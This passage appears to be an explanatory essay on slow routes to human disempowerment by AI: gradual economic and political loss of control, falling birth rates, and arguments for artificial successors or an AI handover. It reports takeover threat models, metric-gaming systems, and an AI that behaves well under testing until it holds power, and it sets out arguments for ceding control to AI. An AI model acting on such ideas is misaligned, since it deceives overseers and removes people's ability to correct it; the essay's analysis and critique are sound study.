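Suppose a freight company replaces its drivers and planners with AI. Its profits rise, and it spends some of them lobbying against a law that requires a person to approve safety decisions. The former drivers can no longer threaten to strike, and their union has less money for lobbying. The government now collects more tax from the company than it did from the drivers, so ministers listen to the company. The company also pays for a campaign about accidents that human supervisors caused, and uses AI to adapt the message to each listener. After a few years, most voters think human approval is dangerous and the government repeals the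 law, so the next company to automate doesn't have to lobby against it.

Feedback like this need not end in total loss. Suppose people lose 10 percent of their influence, and every loss causes a further loss k times as large after its effects have passed through the other systems. The total is then

10 × (1 + k + k² + …) = 10 / (1 − k) percent.

If k is 0.5, people lose a total of 20 percent of their influence. They lose all of it only if k is at least 0.9. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think k is above zero but don't estimate its size.

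Losses can also provoke resistance, which would make k smaller. In the freight example, the drivers might win public sympathy, or one bad accident might save the law. Jedlička objects that the paper leaves out opposition, and also points out that gradual scenarios tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A pause of even a few years would give people time to pass laws while they still had influence.

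### Why aligning each AI system would not be enough

The freight company's AI did only what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues conclude from cases like this that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

Suppose ten owners are each deciding whether to automate their company. Each owner who automates gains 5 units but also weakens the public's control over government, which makes all ten owners lose 1 unit each. Automating therefore leaves an owner 4 units better off whatever the others do, and an honest AI adviser would have to tell each owner that it is the better choice. But if all ten automate, each gains 5 units and loses 10, ending up 5 units worse off than if nobody had.

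A good adviser would also suggest a binding agreement between the ten. Duvenaud calls this sort of help the biggest reason for hope, because aligned AI could warn people early and help them cooperate. But he says it might fail, because people can see a disaster coming and still be unable to coordinate, as they were before the First World War. He also says governments may not let everyone have a fully loyal AI. They have good reason to stop AI from helping terrorists, but they could use similar rules to stop it from helping people organise an effective protest, while their own systems did whatever they asked. Duvenaud says it isn't clear whether better coordination or stronger competition would have the larger effect in the long run.

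*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Even if a system meets an agreed standard of alignment before its release, its actions then change a society full of feedback loops and tipping points. To choose actions with good consequences, it would have to predict those changes as well as understand what people want.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, so aligned AI might run things better and even increase people's effective control over events. Its guess is that the paper's scenarios are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The paper's argument does have a gap here, because shareholders and presidents whose AI systems obey them will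 presumably use those systems to keep their own power. Most people could then lose their influence to a small group, which would be terrible but would leave some humans in charge.

### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues begin with measurement. The labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital or land, already gives a rough idea of how much the economy depends on people. They suggest also measuring how much popular content AI produces, how often people turn to AI for emotional support, and how complicated legislation has become.

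Other proposals would limit the role of AI. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict what AI systems may own, and governments could tax the income from AI and spend the money to keep people involved. These measures would give up some of the benefits of AI. A company or country that refused them would gain an advantage over those that complied, so the rules would need to be international to last.

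People could also become better at exercising control. The paper suggests faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that would represent people in negotiations too fast for humans to follow. The delegates would help only if they were loyal, and people would have to judge their loyalty while understanding less and less of what they did. The most ambitious proposal is research into how to align a whole civilization, which would draw on fields such as ecology and institutional economics as well as computer science.

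The paper's website says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with most of the paper's diagnosis and knows of no good solution either, since all the known options seem horrible to him.

Duvenaud suspects that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, though this also frightens him because a mistake could become permanent. In his account, people now have a lot of influence but coordinate badly. AI should make coordination easier while human influence declines, so the outcome may depend on whether people can still shape agreements when they become possible.

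That is a reason to act early. The token-tax proposal would tax AI use by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. It calls for governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The same reasoning implies that passing it isn't enough, since a government that later stopped needing its citizens could repeal the tax or keep the money.

### Christiano and Kasirzadeh

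Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it, and an AI system that aims only to lower that number will use whichever works. At first the measure and the real goal improve together. Later the measure keeps improving while the goal gets worse, and by then human judgment may be too weak to correct the course. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this is likely enough to worry about, but doesn't present any of its objections as decisive.

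Christiano's slow failure overlaps with the fourth claim of *Gradual Disempowerment*, but it depends on AI systems pursuing the wrong target, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if every system understood exactly what its user meant. The second half of Christiano's essay, about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, is even further from their view. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely dangers arise in a world where very few humans understand the most important domains, which sounds much closer to their view.

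Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also involves no single villain, but it requires a shock to bring down a society that smaller harms have already weakened. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) mixes the two ideas. It defines gradual loss of control in Kasirzadeh's way, with a critical event at the end, but illustrates it with Kulveit and colleagues' economic scenario, in which, without any shock, people lose their jobs and finally can't afford to survive.

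Backup power stations, secure networks and trusted news sources would all help against the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. They would help much less against gradual disempowerment, because even an extremely resilient society can be run without people. Its resilience might even make the change harder to reverse.

### Developments since January 2025

The argument has changed little. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a version in the proceedings of the July 2025 ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, makes the same case under a blunter title. Most of the new work is an attempt to make the claims testable.

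Deger Turan, a co-author who heads the forecasting platform Metaculus, has been working with Kulveit and others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions for forecasters. Duvenaud explained that disempowerment is hard to measure because a person who makes every decision with the help of AI may be gaining power or losing it, and the two can look the same for years. He compared people to a turkey that takes each meal as evidence of the farmer's good intentions. Even the share of national income that goes to humans could mislead, because hybrids of humans and AI might fight for the right to count as human.

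Duvenaud was also helping to train language models only on text written before a cut-off date such as 1930. Researchers can ask such a model to predict the headlines of 1940, check its predictions against what happened, and then ask a current model to predict the 2030s in the same way. This could show which kinds of social change are predictable, although AI may make the coming decades less like the past.

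*David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, an article by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, reports on a 2025 meeting about life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human mental work. Duvenaud said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected after AGI. The organisers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* lists Kasirzadeh and Turan as speakers for the next meeting.

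In the paper, people could lose control without any sudden event. In the most important revision to that view, Duvenaud said in the 80,000 Hours interview that the most likely future is a mixture, in which gradual disempowerment continues until much of the military is automated and people have lost touch with the state, and then a coup or some other fast takeover finishes the process. If he is right, the gradual and abrupt scenarios overlap, and adding separate estimates for them would count some futures twice.

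Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. He meant a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, including futures where people survive only as poor digital copies. He said the figure would fall to 5 or 10 percent if he thought a flourishing competition among machines was valuable in itself.

His co-author Raymond Douglas has written more about democracy. In online comments, he calls democratic oversight of AI a large and complex challenge, but says "I really really don't want to give up on it". Some people who worry about AI would accept a brief near-dictatorship as part of a plan to get through the transition safely. Douglas would prefer that to doom, but he would accept a somewhat higher risk of doom to avoid a near-dictatorship.

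## The view that people will stop having children

Humanity could also die out because people have too few children, generation after generation. In this demographic version of the argument, machines change what people want or what they think they can afford, and so people have fewer children. The machines kill nobody and need not take power from anyone, and this could happen even under governments that serve people well.

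### Čapek's play

The idea is more than a century old. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", a factory sells artificial workers and soldiers worldwide. A newspaper reports that another week has passed without a single birth. Helena, the factory manager's wife, asks Dr Gall, one of the factory's scientists, why there are no more children. He first says that nobody knows, then that people "are becoming superfluous" after only thirty years of competition.

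Čapek gives no mechanism beyond that, but he is more specific about why nobody stops it. The universities petition for limits on robot production and warn that mankind will die out "through lack of fertility". The company's shareholders refuse, governments want more robots for their armies, and manufacturers keep ordering them. Gall thinks people would stone anyone who proposed closing the factory, because robots are so convenient. This is much the same competitive pressure that Hendrycks describes.

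In Paul Selver's English version of the play *RUR*, the robots order each other to kill everyone before the lack of births can end humanity. According to Jerz, this version changed the play quite a bit.

### Subhash Kak's forecast

In modern versions of this view, AI partners could replace human ones, the loss of jobs could make children seem pointless or unaffordable, and entertainment could take up the attention that people used to give each other.

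Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University, argues mainly that AI will discourage people from having children by taking jobs. NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* (2025) quotes his remarks to the New York Post. He believes that computers will never be conscious but will do "literally all that we do", and that people will hesitate to have children who are destined to be unemployed. Mind Matters' *If AI Takes Too Many Jobs, Could the Birth Rate Plummet?* (2025) adds, from the same newspaper report, that children are already very expensive to raise. Kak's book *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* also describes a cultural change. According to a review in India Currents, he thinks societies value raising children less because people find it less fulfilling, and he expects AI to make the decline steeper than demographers forecast.

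The famous figure of 100 million people has less support than the headlines implied. Kak attributed it to unnamed demographers, who suggest that the population could fall that far "in 2300 or 2380". He added that he was not saying current trends would continue, only that they are very hard to reverse. Neither news report includes a calculation of how much a given loss of jobs would reduce births.

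Mind Matters quotes the social scientists Brad Wilcox and Grant Martsolf, who argue that men with good jobs are more likely to marry and to stay married. They cite a Harvard study in which a couple's risk of divorce rose by 33 percent if the husband was unemployed but did not rise if the wife was. But these men were out of work in a society where most other men had jobs. If nearly everyone were unemployed, a man without a job might not seem a worse marriage prospect than other men.

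Losing work could even raise the birth rate. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) note in *Long-term population projections* that in many countries women's education and paid work delayed marriage and childbearing, which contributed to the decline in birth rates. People living on something like Moravec's universal pension would have more time for children, but those who lost their jobs and had no other income would be in the situation Kak describes. Kak's argument therefore depends partly on whether anyone provides for the unemployed.

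### How low the birth rate would have to go

Replacement fertility, about 2.1 births per woman, is slightly above two because births include a few more boys than girls and some children die before they can become parents. If women have F children instead, each generation is F/2.1 times as large as the one before. Ignoring differences in age, a population of N₀ will therefore become, after g generations,

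N = N₀ × (F/2.1)^g

If the population starts at 8.2 billion and a generation lasts 30 years, it would fall to 100 million in about 390 years at 1.5 births per woman, or about 180 years at 1.0. To reach 100 million by 2300, the whole world would have to average about 1.3 births per woman for nine generations.

Demographers use a more careful method that tracks the number of people of each age. Basten, Lutz and Scherbov (2013) did this for 13 world regions in *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*. They assumed that every region would move to the same birth rate by 2030 or 2050 and then stay there, while life expectancy rose to a maximum of 90, 100 or 120 years. In the table, the low end of each of their ranges is for a maximum of 90 years and the high end is for 120.

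| Births per woman | Formula: years until 100 million | Formula: population after nine generations | Basten and colleagues: population in 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 725 | 1.6 billion | 2.7–3.9 billion |
| 1.5 | 390 | 400 million | 720 million–1.1 billion |
| 1.25 | 255 | 77 million | 160–280 million |
| 1.0 | 180 | 10 million | 30–60 million |

The formula gives smaller populations mainly because it leaves out momentum. A population that has been growing contains many young people, and their children keep the total up for decades even if each couple has only one. In the 1.25 scenario, the world still has 8.2 billion people in 2050. Interpolating between the last two rows suggests that a population of 100 million in 2300 would require a world average between 1.1 and 1.2, not 1.3, and the world would have to reach that average by the middle of this century.

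Spears and colleagues assume a later decline. They follow the United Nations' central projection until 2100, then move every country gradually towards a common birth rate. If that rate is 1.2 children per woman, the average in East Asia when they wrote, the population falls to 1 billion in 2340 and 500 million in 2380. By then it is halving about every 40 years, and at that pace it would reach 100 million around 2470. They stress that they are working out what would follow from an assumed birth rate, not making a prediction.

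A population of 100 million would still be larger than Germany's is now. At 1.3 births per woman, it would take about another 490 years to fall to 40,000, the highest estimate mentioned earlier for the smallest population that could last.

The demographers David Swanson and Jeff Tayman have forecast that humanity will end in 2339, based on the fall in fertility between 2019 and 2024, according to New Scientist's *Feedback* (2025). At a steady rate of one birth per woman, the formula still gives about 3.6 million people in 2339, so extinction by then would require the birth rate to keep falling towards zero. The forecast also has a poor basis, because it projects three centuries from five years that include a pandemic.

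### Birth rates before and after AI

The world is still far above 1.3. The United Nations' 2024 estimate was 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. More than half of all countries were below 2.1. The UN expected the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, it put the chance of a peak within this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier.

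The decline may be much faster than that projection. In *Terra Incognita*, an August 2026 paper on the economics of a shrinking world population, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that global fertility is probably already below the replacement rate. They put that rate at about 2.2 births per woman because more children die young in poor countries. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion in 2056. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they fitted a model to 236 countries and separated the trend that all countries share from each country's own. The country-specific trend was downward in 219 of them, and none had levelled off.

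Some countries' fertility rates are already lower than Kak's number requires. Singapore's fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in the decade to 2025, and South Korea's is about 0.8, even after rising for two years. Low birth rates are no longer limited to rich countries. Thompson points out in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that Thailand's rate is lower than Europe's, and Mexico City's is lower than Tokyo's.

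But most of this decline happened before AI could have had much to do with it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it could hardly have affected births before the second half of 2023. According to Basten and colleagues, the world average fell from 4.9 births per woman in the 1960s to 2.6 by the time they wrote. The rate among Shanghai's registered residents fell to 0.64 in 2003. A survey five years later found that they wanted only 1.07 children on average, although most couples were by then allowed two. Respondents may have given the answer they thought the government wanted, but Basten and colleagues judge that even a generous correction for this would leave the figure well below replacement.

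Nobody has fully explained the decline in fertility. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick concluded that income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanization each fail to fit the whole pattern. India's fertility, for example, fell below replacement even though few women there have paid jobs and most still start having children young. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, attribute the decline to "shifting priorities". In their view, norms about work, gender and parenting have changed, adults have more ways to spend their time and money, and parenthood has become less central to people's lives.

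This history makes Kak's world average of 1.2 easier to believe, since large populations have gone lower without AI. But it weakens the case for AI as the cause. If fertility did fall to 1.2, most of the causes might be ones that were already at work in Shanghai in 2003.

To lower the world's fertility rate from 2.2 births per woman to 1.3 by itself, AI would have to prevent about four in every ten births. There is no sign yet of an effect nearly that large.

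### Phones and AI companions

The closest evidence for the claim about entertainment concerns smartphones. AFP's *Killing the mood* (2026) reports on new American studies that identify the smartphone as a key cause of falling births. Boggs's *Could your iPhone be to blame for America's baby decline?* (2026) describes a study which found that the spread of smartphones may explain nearly half of the fall in US fertility since 2007, partly through its effects on relationships and intimacy. The financial crisis began at about the same time as the iPhone, so their effects are hard to separate by timing alone. If the estimate is roughly right, though, smartphones have lowered the birth rate within 20 years, even though nobody designed them to. An AI system that can talk and flirt indefinitely might be a stronger substitute for company than a phone.

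In *Counterfeit Connections*, a 2025 survey by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, almost one in five American adults, and almost a third of young men, said they had chatted with an AI system that simulates a romantic partner. Trying such a chatbot doesn't mean giving up on human partners, and surveys like this can't show whether AI draws people away from dating or appeals to people who weren't dating anyway.

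In a 2025 randomized trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues, almost a thousand people used different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialized less with other people. But the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not how long people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Four weeks is also too short to show whether using a chatbot affects marriage or having children.

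AI companions lower the birth rate only if some of their users would otherwise have found a partner and had a child. They could raise it if shy people used them to practise conversation and then went on more dates. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to follow users and comparable non-users for years and count relationships and births.

In July 2026, without waiting for that evidence, China's government banned companion chatbots from encouraging deep emotional dependence and from having virtual relationships with minors (The News International, *China targets AI companion chatbots as birth rates crisis deepens*, 2026). China's population had shrunk for four years in a row, to 1.405 billion in 2025. *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026) also links the rules to the country's record-low birth rate. The rules are some evidence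 that states will regulate AI if they think it threatens births, but they don't show that AI does threaten births.

### Families that stay large

The formula treats everyone alike, but some groups have many more children than others. Suppose 1 percent of people belong to communities where women have four children, and everyone else averages 1.3. If each generation has as many children as its parents did, the communities make up almost half of humanity after four generations. The total population reaches its low point, roughly 2.3 billion, at about that time and then grows again.

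This is a serious problem for any forecast that runs for centuries at one average birth rate. But it depends on children staying in the community. If half of them left and adopted the habits of the majority, each woman would have two children who carried on the tradition, and the community would slowly shrink. Groups such as the Amish keep most of their children, partly by limiting contact with the outside world and its technology.

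High fertility has been less durable in other groups. Aris reports that fertility is now falling fastest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less-educated women, the groups whose births kept up the average in earlier projections. High fertility may last longer in religious communities that deliberately keep apart. Slow extinction through births alone would require fertility to fall in every one of these communities too, and AI companions seem unlikely to appeal to people who refuse to own a television.

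### Policy and time

So far, governments have had little success in raising births. Singapore committed almost S$7 billion (about US$5.5 billion) to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, after annual births fell below 30,000 for the first time. Spears and colleagues observe that once a country's fertility has dropped below replacement, it has almost always stayed there. Basten and colleagues discuss one possible reason, the "low fertility trap", in which people who grow up among small families come to want small families, so each generation is harder to persuade to have more children.

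There is a lot of time to find something better. Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* points out that East Asia, probably the hardest-hit region, will still have 50 percent more people in 2100 than it had in 1920, when Western writers were terrified by the size of its population. Delay would mean fewer people, but it need not mean extinction. In the scenarios of Spears and colleagues, the world population settles at about 8 billion if birth rates start returning to replacement in 2125, and at between 2 and 4 billion if they start in 2175.

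Some forecasters assume that fertility will recover. Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* describes a projection whose range for 2300 lies far above Kak's 100 million. The forecasters assumed that the world's average fertility rate would not fall below 1.2 children per woman or stay that low for long, because a rate of 1.2 would shrink each generation by about 40 percent. That is a reasonable guess about how societies would react, but because the projection assumes this reaction, it isn't independent evidence for it.

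### What AI could change in the other direction

AI might make children much easier to raise. Robots could cook, clean and get up with the baby at night, and AI tutors could replace expensive schools. If money and exhaustion stop people from having children, births would rise. Singapore's experience suggests that money is not the main obstacle, which weakens both this hope and Kak's point about the cost of children. But a household robot might still help, because it could free up parents' evenings, which payments don't do.

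Longer lives would offset only part of the decline. In the table, raising the maximum life expectancy from 90 to 120 adds 120 million people in 2300 at 1.25 births per woman, but the population is still falling, because the extra 30 years keep each generation alive for longer without making the next one larger. If medicine ended ageing altogether, the population could stop shrinking even with very few births, but neither projection includes that case.

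Artificial wombs would remove the need for pregnancy and the biological deadline for having children. They would greatly help people who can't have the children they want, or who want to start at 50. They would do little for people who don't want to be parents, and that group accounts for much of the decline in births if Kearney and Levine are right.

Sumner thinks all this makes long-range forecasts of fertility almost impossible. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, he imagines three futures: AI progress slows dramatically, billions of robots with human-level intelligence take over almost all jobs, or superintelligence changes the world in ways he cannot picture. A projection to 2300 that holds today's motives fixed is about the first future, while Kak's argument is about the second.

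In the second or third, a state could use artificial wombs and robot carers to raise as many children as it liked, whether or not anyone wanted to be a parent. But it would need a reason to want more people. If Duvenaud is right that states will stop needing their citizens' work, taxes and military service, they would lose the usual reasons for worrying about a falling birth rate.

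## The view that artificial minds would be worthy heirs or rulers

Successionists would welcome worthy artificial minds as humanity's heirs, and may not mind whether any humans survive. Supporters of a handover want people to live on under the direction of an AI, and many see this as the safest way to keep humans alive. Commentators often treat the two views as one because both involve humans giving up control.

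### Children of the mind

Moravec gave successionism its best-known image in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which described intelligent machines as offspring that inherit human knowledge instead of genes. In his scenario, robots take over Earth's industries in stages and then spread into space. He thought people should feel no more defeated by this than parents usually do when their children outdo them, and that people should step aside once they had nothing left to contribute.

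Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of training AI by reward, adds that succession is inevitable. In talks since 2023 and a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he has argued that nobody can decide for everyone to stop, because no single authority runs the world. He says researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. He concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people, and that humanity should prepare for this rather than resist it.

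The step from intelligence to power is the weakest part of the prediction, since the cleverest people don't run most countries. Even if the whole prediction is right, it doesn't follow that succession is good. Death is inevitable too, and people still try to postpone it. Sutton welcomes succession for a separate reason. He sees designed minds as the next great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He thinks people can choose to be proud of having started it, but he gives little reason for that pride to people who don't already feel it.

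Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur and writer, is more selective about which minds should succeed humanity. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. He doubts that a race between companies will produce such a mind, so he wants governments to coordinate to slow the race down. Successionists can therefore also be very worried about the current direction of AI.

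A different argument appeals to the interests of people alive today. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that making such beings could give our lives more meaning, partly by providing a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that continue after we die. A scientist who spends thirty years on a disease, for example, would see less point in the work if nobody would be around to benefit from it. But this argument gives us no reason to stop having human children, and it works only if the artificial offspring are enough like us to care about the same things.

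### Shiller's argument for replacement

The most careful defence of successionism is by the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). His argument can be set out like this:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, emotion and creativity.
2. These minds need not inherit human failings such as ageing, cruelty and impossible desires, so their lives could be much better than ours.
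3. Land, energy and effort are limited, and they would do more good supporting artificial lives than human ones.
4. Humanity could come to an end gradually and in relative comfort, at little cost to the people alive at the time.
5. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
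6. So once such minds are possible, people should bring about the end of humanity and devote its resources to them.

Shiller takes the claims about technology for granted and focuses on the moral principle, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from cases like climate change. Suppose a country burns all its coal and leaves behind a hotter world. The decision also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after about a century the population is made up of different people than would otherwise have lived. If their lives are worth living, the decision made none of them worse off, because they would not have existed otherwise. Most people still think that burning the coal was wrong.

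Shiller infers that we have reason to care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. If it is wrong to choose a much worse future for a small benefit to ourselves, he finds it hard to see why we would have no reason to make a small sacrifice for a much better one. He adds that almost every large policy has both good and bad effects on the far future, so a morality that counted only the bad effects would forbid almost all of them.

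Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways of replacing humanity. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, in "a gradual petering out of humanity", and anyone who wanted natural children could still have them. The last humans would have the company of their artificial progeny as well as each other. Shiller leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do.

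Shiller answers three objections. Some people think struggle and weakness give life its depth. He replies that designers could include as much struggle as was good for their creations, and that it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. Others would rather use medicine to improve humans. He expects it to be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that weren't designed for repair, and adds that even perfected humans would need a lot of farmland. Still others value humans for the variety they add to the world. He replies that artificial minds could vary far more than humans do, and that if that isn't enough, a "token number" of humans could live on in small communities.

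That last concession weakens Shiller's argument more than he admits. If keeping some humans takes few resources, the argument supports having fewer humans rather than none. How many fewer depends on how scarce resources are, and Shiller considers only Earth's. Less than a billionth of the sun's light reaches Earth, so successors that could build in space, as Moravec expected, could leave people the whole planet and lose almost none of their resources.

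The harm to living people may not be small either. Shiller compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of our own race or sex. But harm to the living counts under his principle, and people who long for human grandchildren will be just as unhappy without them even if their wish is a bias. He could answer that their unhappiness is small compared with a utopia that lasts for millions of years. But almost any sacrifice looks small by that comparison, including forced extinction, which he rules out.

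### Peaceful decline from an impartial standpoint

A gradual, voluntary decline is the easiest kind of extinction to defend from an impartial standpoint, which gives nobody extra weight for belonging to our species. Nobody dies early, and every couple has the number of children it wants. Greaves also takes this standpoint in holding that replacement by sentient minds need not be a catastrophe.

But impartial people can have very different reasons for accepting the decline. Torres, who thinks that only the process of going extinct can be bad, could accept it because it harms no one. On this view, an empty planet afterwards would be no loss, so there would be no need to build successors. Shiller thinks that good future lives count in favour of a choice, so he has a strong reason to build successors and would see extinction without them as a terrible waste. If the successors turned out to feel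 nothing, the outcome would therefore be much worse on his view than on Torres's.

An impartial standpoint can also support sharing the future with AI systems. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of online posts, Barnett expects even unaligned AI systems to be conscious and to share many human moral concepts. He would include them in the legal system and give them some control of the future, as people do with children who don't share their exact values. This wouldn't require humans to die out, although the earlier growth-rate calculation shows how a faster-growing partner could end up with nearly everything. Barnett's argument also depends on the machines being conscious.

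### Successors without consciousness

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom returns to his "uninhabited society", in which competition leaves only minds without experiences. He describes a civilization of technological marvels with nobody there to benefit, and calls it "a Disneyland without children". If Shiller's artificial successors had no experiences, replacing humans with them would destroy nearly everything Shiller wants to increase.

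Shiller expects conscious machines mainly because of a comparison with animals. We think animals have experiences because they behave somewhat as we do and similar brain processes produce that behaviour. He thinks that if artificial neurons did the same work as natural ones and produced the same behaviour, we would be under considerable pressure to conclude that the machines have experiences too.

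This is reasonable for a machine that closely copies a brain. It is much less convincing for language models. They learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain and love, so they could produce moving descriptions of their own whether or not they felt anything. Shiller calls doubts about whether we could ever know if a machine feels anything "a very reasonable stance", but says they don't change the moral question. That may be fair as philosophy, but people might have to decide whether to replace themselves before they knew.

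Suppose there are 100 units of resources. Each unit produces 1 unit of well-being if it supports people, 10 if it supports conscious artificial minds, and none if it supports unconscious ones.

| Choice | Well-being if the successors are conscious | Well-being if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for people | 100 | 100 |
| Give everything to successors | 1,000 | 0 |
| Give successors 99 percent | 991 | 1 |

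Suppose the future is worth 1,000 if it belongs to conscious successors, 100 if it belongs to people, and nothing if it belongs to successors that aren't conscious. If the chance that the successors are conscious is 20 percent, giving them everything has an expected value of 200, twice that of keeping everything for people. But it also carries an 80 percent chance of leaving nothing of value. Keeping 1 percent for people lowers the expected value only to 199, and it leaves people alive who could discover the mistake. If those people could then take back the other 99 percent, the expected value would rise to about 278.

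The numbers are invented, but the ranking doesn't depend much on them. A successionist who isn't certain that the successors would be conscious should want some people to survive and keep enough power to reverse the decision.

### Consent and survival

Nobody has asked humanity whether it wants artificial successors. Faggella wants people to settle that question before anyone builds them, but most of the people it affects have never heard of it. Even a vote in favor would not be enough for Shiller's version of the view, because he rules out forcing replacement on people who don't want it.

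His version is also very hard to achieve without force. A voluntary decline can make humanity much smaller, but it probably can't end it, because a small group that refused to take part and kept its children in the community could eventually make the population grow again, as with the large families discussed earlier. To prevent this, somebody would have to stop these families from having children or take away the land they lived on.

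The definition of human extinction used so far counts humanity as surviving only if it has biological descendants. Many successionists would say that humanity doesn't really end, because its knowledge and values live on in the machines. But knowledge can outlive the society that produced it. Greek geometry has outlived the ancient states in which it arose, which is a good thing, but it doesn't mean that those states survived. Machines that carry on mathematics may satisfy someone who cares about mathematics, but not someone who cares about people.

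The comparison with children is also misleading because children can usually flourish without their parents dying out. And they have bodies and feelings like their parents', which is one reason parents can trust them with the family's affairs. A machine could inherit all of human science without any human kindness. Even if the first successors were kind, competition among them could favour others that were not, and by then there might be no people left to intervene.

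### Becoming posthuman

The journalist Sigal Samuel, quoted in Torres (2026), defines successionists in Vox as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even if humanity went extinct. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres argues that the debate about successionism draws attention away from a more widespread wish for a "posthuman" species to take over from the biological one. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley who reject successionism still want this, and hope to join the new species themselves by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers.

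One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive. Altman also signed up with a company that offers to preserve people's brains so that someone can digitise them later. Torres also cites Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Amodei has written that digital human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits, though he says this carries risks.

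Torres distinguishes a coexistence view, in which posthumans live alongside ordinary people, from a replacement view, in which ordinary people disappear. Torres thinks coexistence is implausible because posthumans would have no use for ordinary people, who would be taking up valuable resources.

Torres is right that someone can reject AI successors and still favour a future with no biological humans. This is the conversion route to extinction. But someone can also want posthumans to exist without wanting humans to disappear, even if the first would lead to the second. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out. Calling such people "pro-extinctionist" assumes that they want the outcome Torres predicts.

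Elon Musk's remarks show how hard it can be to tell these views apart. In a 2014 tweet, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main operating system. *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis's March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine, opens with that tweet. In October 2026, Musk wrote that if humans were such a bootloader, sending superintelligence out to other stars would be "a great success condition" for them.

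Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Musk now seems to have made peace with successionism, which he went into AI to fight. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the remark as a new version of his old warning and says he is still concerned about AI safety. The remark leaves open whether humans survive, and so does the metaphor, because an actual bootloader stays on the computer and runs again at the next restart. Musk has also backed technology to connect brains to computers so that people can keep an advantage, which is closer to the wish that Torres describes than to leaving everything to machines. Davis is much clearer, holding that "humans exist as an intermediary step".

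### The case for a handover

Handover became a public controversy in late 2026. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had written an essay defending the idea of AI in positions of control and describing several versions of it. Teslo thinks Alexander favours the version he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity. He suggests prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit".

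This is hard to dispute if the condition holds, because an AI that understood people's interests better than they did, and cared about them as much, would usually make better decisions than the people who overruled it. But people would have to know that the condition held, and Teslo doubts that they ever could. Hendrycks's point about tests applies here too, since an AI that recognised it was being tested could behave well until it was in charge.

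Others accept a handover without much enthusiasm. An employee at a large AI company told Teslo that it wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than everyone dying, his greatest fear.

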